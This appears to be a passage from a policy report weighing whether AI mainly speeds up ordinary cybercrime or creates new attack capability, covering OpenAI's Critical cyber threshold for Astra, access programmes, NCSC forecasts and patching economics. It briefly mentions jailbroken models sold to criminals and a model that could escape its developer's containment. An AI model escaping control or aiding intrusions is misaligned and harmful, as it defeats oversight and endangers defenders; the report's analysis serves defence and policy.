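Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new security rules. This complied with the framework if the new rules counted as those safeguards, or if the requirement did not apply to a model that only might be Critical.

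OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a revision on 18 August, after Astra had already come close to that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework and covered training as well as release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. It restarted ten days later.

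On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical definition, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most relevant tests. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal, source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and took control of a computer through it after 29 hours. When the experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some protections, they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

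These results are strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit zero-days without expert guidance. They are weaker evidence about "many hardened real-world critical systems", since they cover only one browser and one operating system, in a laboratory. Irregular tested the model separately and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results may differ because of the targets or the set-up. For example, OpenAI let up to 64 copies of the model work on parts of the task. Given this disagreement, calling the model Critical was the cautious choice.

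OpenAI still sold Astra to the public, with limits on advanced cyber work, because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. This kind of threshold determines how much protection a model needs, so a company can release even a model at the highest level if it believes it has provided that protection.

### Restricting the model or restricting its uses

In April 2026, Anthropic limited all access to Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing. It had set no formal cyber threshold, so it based the decision on a judgement about this model's abilities. The decision resembled staged access, which the 2024 policy had mentioned as an option for models with strong cyber abilities.

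OpenAI has mostly released its general models widely and restricted what people can do with them. It launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Anyone with an account could at first use the model's advanced cyber abilities, but OpenAI required frequent users of the riskier ones to verify their identity. The model also refused plainly harmful requests, and OpenAI could send suspicious ones to a weaker model.

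*OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's cyber access programme grew in April from a limited group to thousands of verified professionals and hundreds of teams defending critical software. Those with the highest access could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, which OpenAI also gave to the American and British government institutes that test AI models. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Everyone could use the model to review and patch code, verified defenders could also use it to analyse malware and confirm flaws, and a separate cyber model was available for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems.

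The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved users more sensitive abilities. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that OpenAI is prioritising defenders with few resources, including water and electricity suppliers, local governments and community banks. A rise in ordinary attacks would hurt these kinds of organisation most.

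Such programmes exist because the safeguards also obstruct defenders. Companies often need a working exploit to tell whether a flaw is dangerous enough to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for such exploits under its standard safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. A small company without verified access can still use the public model to find and patch flaws, but will have trouble proving that a flaw is exploitable.

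Anthropic's approach to Mythos Preview protected better against jailbreaks than OpenAI's approach does, because most attackers could not send the model any requests. But it also excluded nearly every defender. OpenAI's approach reaches far more defenders but depends more on refusals and monitoring. Both are vulnerable to someone who steals a trusted user's account, a risk that OpenAI includes in its plans for Astra.

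### Do the thresholds miss ordinary crime?

One objection is that a threshold based on expert feats lets through models that could do great harm in less impressive ways. Attackers do not need a model that works "without human intervention". A model that needs a hint from a person every few hours may fall short of Critical but be almost as useful to a gang as one that needs no help. Even a model that cannot find a zero-day could cause the surge of attacks on weak companies that Murphy and Stone expect.

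The High level addresses only part of this objection, because OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If an ordinary ransomware attack costs its victim $200,000, it would take a million of them to do $200 billion of damage. Even NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage, would fall far short. OpenAI's High safeguards are also meant to stop long, coordinated campaigns, which it distinguishes from "conventional cyber abuse" such as phishing, password theft, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. So although the definition of High is about scale, it is not mainly meant for the crimes that most people on the acceleration side worry about.

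The legal definition sets a lower threshold, but applies it only to single incidents. OpenAI's governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". NotPetya would easily qualify. Ten thousand separate ransomware attacks at $200,000 each would do $2 billion of damage, but none would come near the threshold. OpenAI could still count such a wave of attacks, because the definition does not exclude other severe harms, but the threshold does not require it to.

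OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get the most attention, and that safety measures outside the framework cover many smaller harms. It bans abusive customers and trains its models to refuse harmful requests, whether or not a model is rated High under the framework. This is a reasonable but partial answer, because bans come after somebody has started to misuse a model, whereas a threshold can force a developer to act before release.

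Developers also have a reason to set thresholds on expert feats that holds even if AI mainly accelerates crime. They need to know whether their models can escape the systems meant to contain them. A model that can break out of a well-secured system might also break out of its developer's own. The 2025 framework warned that such a model could undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk, and the intrusion at Hugging Face the next year made that warning more concrete.

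### Can anyone test for scale?

The opposite objection is that thresholds based on scale or cost are hard to test. A tester can check whether a model has taken control of a browser, but checking whether it "removes existing bottlenecks" requires knowing what limits real criminals. For many gangs, that may be laundering money, which no simulated network includes. Google DeepMind's threshold of a tenfold cost reduction is more specific, but it is still hard to apply because published estimates of what attacks cost vary enormously.

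Developers have two main answers, and the first is to study attacks in more detail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write scenarios that specify the type of attacker, target and method, then look for the bottlenecks where AI would help most. This makes the companies' assumptions visible, though they can still be wrong.

The second answer is to use easier tests as a warning and treat a model as dangerous unless the results rule that out, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Developers then don't have to prove that attacks would increase, but the rating gives little information about how dangerous a model is. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating as GPT-5.3-Codex, although it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release in between.

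Critics also object that the developers judge themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the standard for High safeguards very vague and finds it unclear how much assurance would be enough. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's new capability levels but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. At OpenAI, an internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient and the company's leaders decide, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI promises to publish its main test results, and to use outside testers when it considers deeper testing necessary and good testers are available. Outsiders can therefore challenge some of OpenAI's evidence, as Irregular's findings on Astra show, but they cannot overrule its decision.

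## Does the line between faster crime and new capability hold?

Developers' thresholds mostly cover both acceleration and new capability, but people who advise defenders often have to put one of them first.

### Who puts which danger first?

CSIS makes the bluntest case for acceleration. It calls the fears that followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview "understandable, but misplaced", because it considers the urgent problem to be that AI makes existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. Its most representative case is a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. One capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to scan hundreds of servers and refine exploits, but still directed every stage. CSIS limits its claim to the present, accepting that Mythos may be the next step and calling the gap between laboratory results and real attacks significant "for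 now".

Anthropic also ranks exploits as a smaller risk than the rest of the attack. Its September 2026 report finds the risk "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain" (the attack chain) because AI lets attackers work faster and against more systems with fewer resources. CSIS and Anthropic disagree about autonomy. CSIS called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", while Anthropic found that the methods of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anthropic's ranking of exploits is based on attackers who were not using its best exploit-building models.

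Others put the discovery of flaws first. Halstead and Righetti consider elite exploits the main bottleneck for destructive worms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the spy agency GCHQ, took a similar view in May 2025. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that the most significant development would be AI that helps find vulnerabilities and build exploits for them.

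### How good were the British forecasts?

The NCSC has published two forecasts that are old enough to check. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024 and covered two years. It estimated how much AI would help three classes of attacker at five stages of an attack. The NCSC thought advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, which fits the online record of AI hacking incidents, where AI did none of the attack work in 2024. It also expected AI to help most with phishing and other deception. The evidence for this is mixed. In a trial, AI wrote emails as persuasive as experts', but phishing's share of breaches barely changed.

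The agency was wrong about lateral movement, the stage of an attack when an intruder moves from one machine to others. It expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help with this and beginners none. In 2025, Claude Code carried out lateral movement for both the extortionist and the espionage group GTG-1002. Neither was clearly a beginner, so the error is clearest for skilled attackers. It matters because criminals could rarely buy help with this stage.

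In May 2025, the NCSC forecast that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws faster. The one-day PaperCut exploits and exploit_agent, the system that turned security updates into exploits, support this. The NCSC also thought that in the near term only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations. That now looks too narrow, because GTG-10007, a small group that included two undergraduates, used AI to find unknown flaws in a major security product.

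The prediction that fully automated, advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027 is harder to judge. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent, so one such attack would not prove the forecasters wrong. Exploit_agent automatically found and exploited flaws that vendors had already fixed. In AISI's Zero Energy test, two models broke into a hardened network without human help, but nobody was defending it. The prediction has held up so far if only real attacks count, but not if a laboratory demonstration counts too.

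The NCSC's more recent statements show how hard it is to separate the two dangers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency saw nothing new in the weaknesses AI agents were exploiting. It said the agents' tools offered nothing the typical attacker could not already get, yet it also credited the agent frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Both can be true, because a framework can combine old tools, learn immediately from each failure and keep searching long after a person would have stopped. A week later, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

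### When attackers can download the skill

One argument against a firm line is that AI turns rare skill into a product, which Koch calls "capability packaging". On this view, few criminals will find new flaws themselves, but many will use services that adapt public exploits and suggest what to do after a break-in. In May 2026, Koch expected more attackers to be able to run multi-step campaigns in 18 to 36 months, but some could already do so that autumn using free frameworks.

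Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported in July that criminal markets were selling jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were approaching the cyber abilities of the leading closed models. Hackers still tended to prefer Claude and ChatGPT, because running open models took technical skill and a lot of computing power. By November, the NCSC thought attacks were becoming cheaper largely because attackers could combine free frameworks with cheap, capable open models or with access from illegal resellers.

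Several months is a reasonable estimate of the current lag between open and closed models. AISI measured six to ten months in 2025 and less than that in early 2026, but the lag is now uncertain because much stronger closed models have come out since. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model six months behind can complete tasks only 41 percent as long (2^(−6/4.7) = 0.41). But an attack on a poorly defended company may not need the longest tasks, so the lag protects well-defended targets more than ordinary ones.

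AI tools that package hacking skill also have defects that a beginner may not notice. CSIS describes Xanthorox AI, a service that writes malicious code for as little as $300, and says that the output of such tools often contains significant errors. Two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption flaws that came from WormGPT's templates. Axios describes an attack called JadePuffer, in which one hacker's AI agents wrote exploits, stole data and negotiated with the victim. They rewrote one exploit in 31 seconds. The agents did serious damage, encrypting the data in a way that made it impossible to recover, but the hacker may not have been paid, because the bitcoin address they gave may have been invented.

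CSIS therefore expects mid-level attackers to gain the most, because they know enough to correct the AI's mistakes but have lacked the staff to work like elite groups. Its examples include Akira, a ransomware gang that has attacked more than 250 organisations. The line is hardest to draw for groups like this, because extra speed may be all they need to carry out attacks they couldn't manage before.

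### When speed works as well as a new flaw

Slow patching also makes it harder to separate faster crime from new capability. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for organizations that rely on old software, employ too few security staff and install updates late. A publicly known flaw can be as dangerous to them as a secret one.

Suppose one serious flaw in a company's software becomes public each month, and the vendor releases a fix the same day. A slow company installs the fix after 20 days and a quick one after two. If attackers need 15 days to build an exploit, the slow company is exposed for five days a month, or 60 days a year, and the quick one is never exposed. If AI cuts the 15 days to one, the slow company is exposed for 228 days a year and the quick one for 12. During those 228 days, an attacker with an exploit for the public flaw can do as much to the slow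 company as one with a zero-day.

The NCSC predicted this "digital divide" in 2025, between systems that keep pace with AI and a large proportion that do not. Murphy and Stone add that slow companies will not be safe even if they reach the standard of today's best defenders, because attackers will also have become faster by then.

Anthropic also argues that unusual systems used to be fairly safe because attackers had to spend time learning how they worked. Suppose only 40 dental clinics use a certain booking program. A criminal would not spend a week studying it to rob 40 clinics, but might let an AI agent spend an hour on it. If the agent finds an unknown flaw, the criminal has a zero-day, although any competent person could have found it by looking. Here, saving the criminal's time is enough to produce what looks like a new capability.

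Cheap labour also exposes companies that were not previously worth attacking. Murphy and Stone point out that neglecting security may have seemed rational for them. Suppose a company faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing $500,000 to an attack, which it could prevent by spending $20,000 a year. Its expected loss is $5,000 a year, so it does nothing. If cheaper attacks raise the chance to 6 percent, the expected loss rises to $30,000 and the protection is worth buying.

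Such decisions could eventually limit the rise in attacks, but probably not quickly. According to Murphy and Stone, companies tend to increase their security spending sharply only after a successful attack on them. They also have little reason to count the losses that fall on their customers.

### Do hardened targets still need rare skill?

Greater speed helps attackers much less against an organisation that installs updates within hours and watches its network closely. An attacker may need a zero-day to get in and must then avoid detection. CSIS notes that many of Mythos Preview's most powerful exploits were chains of several flaws, and each link gives defenders another chance to catch the attacker. The NCSC says that today's attack frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets.

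The Zero Energy result weakens this argument. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC called it "a significant step up in cyber capability". GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved the test, went on sale on 3 September 2026. If open models are six to ten months behind, one that can solve the test might be available to download between March and July 2027. The skill needed to attack a hardened target may therefore not stay rare for long, although the lag could change and a real network would have defenders trying to stop the attack.

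### Do states and criminals need different things from AI?

The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want. Spies often want one particular person or document. Anthropic's September report describes how GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage group, broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi, then looked for Ukrainian officials and drone makers among the guests and tried to infect their devices. Few criminals would take that much trouble over a few people. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, looked for any company whose passwords or access keys they could find.

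A new flaw is therefore more useful to a spy with one well-guarded target, and speed to a criminal who can choose among thousands of victims. But states also use easy ways in when they exist. Martin reports that the NCSC found state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a fix. Some states also steal money. CSIS estimates that North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

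Even when the likely attacker on critical infrastructure is a state, the expected danger is largely a faster version of a familiar attack. According to Computer Weekly, NCSC head Richard Horne said in June 2026 that hostile states were behind three quarters of the past year's attacks on British infrastructure. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's forecast that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across that infrastructure.

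### Do the two dangers need different safeguards?

Limiting access to the strongest AI models is a response to new capability, but it does little to stop ordinary crime if criminals can use older or open models. Monitoring and bans can hinder ordinary crime, but only on commercial services. The distinction between faster crime and new capability therefore matters when a developer decides how to release a model.

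The line between faster crime and new capability matters less to most defenders. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC considered risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. Yet none of its advice was new. The NCSC mainly wanted organisations to act faster, and it advised them to put fewer systems on the internet and install fixes within hours.

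No update can stop a zero-day, so CSIS advises companies to assume that any one defence will fail. They should divide their networks, give each account only the permissions it needs, and watch for unusual behaviour. These measures also help against a thief with a stolen password, so the freight company could start with them whichever danger it considered greater.

### Will AI help attackers or defenders more?

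AI can find and fix flaws as well as exploit them. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and concluded that there is no single answer to how AI affects the balance. For example, defenders can redesign and monitor their own networks, but attackers choose when and where to strike and may need only one success.

The balance may also depend on how much effort both sides make. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a program has *n* flaws, and attackers and defenders each have an independent chance *p* of finding each one. If the owner installs every fix immediately, attackers can use only the flaws that they found and defenders missed, which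 is *np*(1 − *p*) on average. As investment raises *p*, this number grows until *p* reaches one half and then shrinks.

If an owner never installs fixes, attackers can also use the flaws that defenders found, because each published fix shows them where to look. The number of flaws attackers can use is then *n*[1 − (1 − *p*)²]. The table gives the results for a program with 100 flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the owner installs every fix immediately | Usable flaws if the owner installs none |
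|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 |

Better AI is a danger to the first owner at first and a help later, but it keeps making things worse for the second, even when defenders use it. Most real owners are somewhere in between. The calculation also overstates the danger to the second owner, because attackers cannot turn every fix into a working exploit, as the PHP flaws showed. It leaves out the new flaws that developers add when they change a program.

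Defenders are already using AI to find many flaws. Martin describes Project DROMOS, in which the British government uses frontier AI to search its own networks and has found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical. In early November, officials had not seen exploitation rise in line with the record number of fixes. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, though this does not show how much attacks rose overall.

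Installing the fixes is harder to automate. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works and often loses little when one fails (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A defender's AI gets no such signal, and its mistakes affect the systems it is meant to protect. A bad update could stop the freight company's staff from logging in or its trucks from leaving the depot, much as a ransomware attack would. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

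The NCSC's 2026 annual review nevertheless says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can change them. This is compatible with Chismon's warning because his is about the near term. The review adds that defenders will need investment and discipline to use this advantage, and trailing-edge organisations have little of either.

### Which victims does each view describe?

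The acceleration view best describes small companies, clinics, schools and local councils that install updates late and have nobody watching their networks at night. It also describes people who lose money to fraud, since a scammer does not need a software flaw to deceive them, and it applies to many large organisations. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that 88 percent of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of real accounts. One of the four is exploiting internet-facing software, so some of these attacks may have used zero-days.

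The new capability view best describes the threat to organisations that ordinary criminals have mostly been unable to break into, such as well-run banks, large cloud companies and defence ministries. They install fixes quickly, so faster N-day attacks add less to their risk. The main threat to them is an attacker whose AI finds a flaw before the vendor does and then gets through the network unnoticed. The view also fits an official or weapons designer whom a foreign state is determined to spy on.

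Infrastructure operators need both views, because many face capable hostile states and run old equipment that is hard to update. Constantin cites a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russian intelligence. The attack failed but could have cut power to 500,000 people.

Companies that entrust their data to others also need both. In one case from Anthropic's September report, an attacker used a website flaw to break into a software supplier and took data belonging to thousands of its customers. A bank with well-defended systems can lose its records this way, through a fairly ordinary attack on a less secure supplier.
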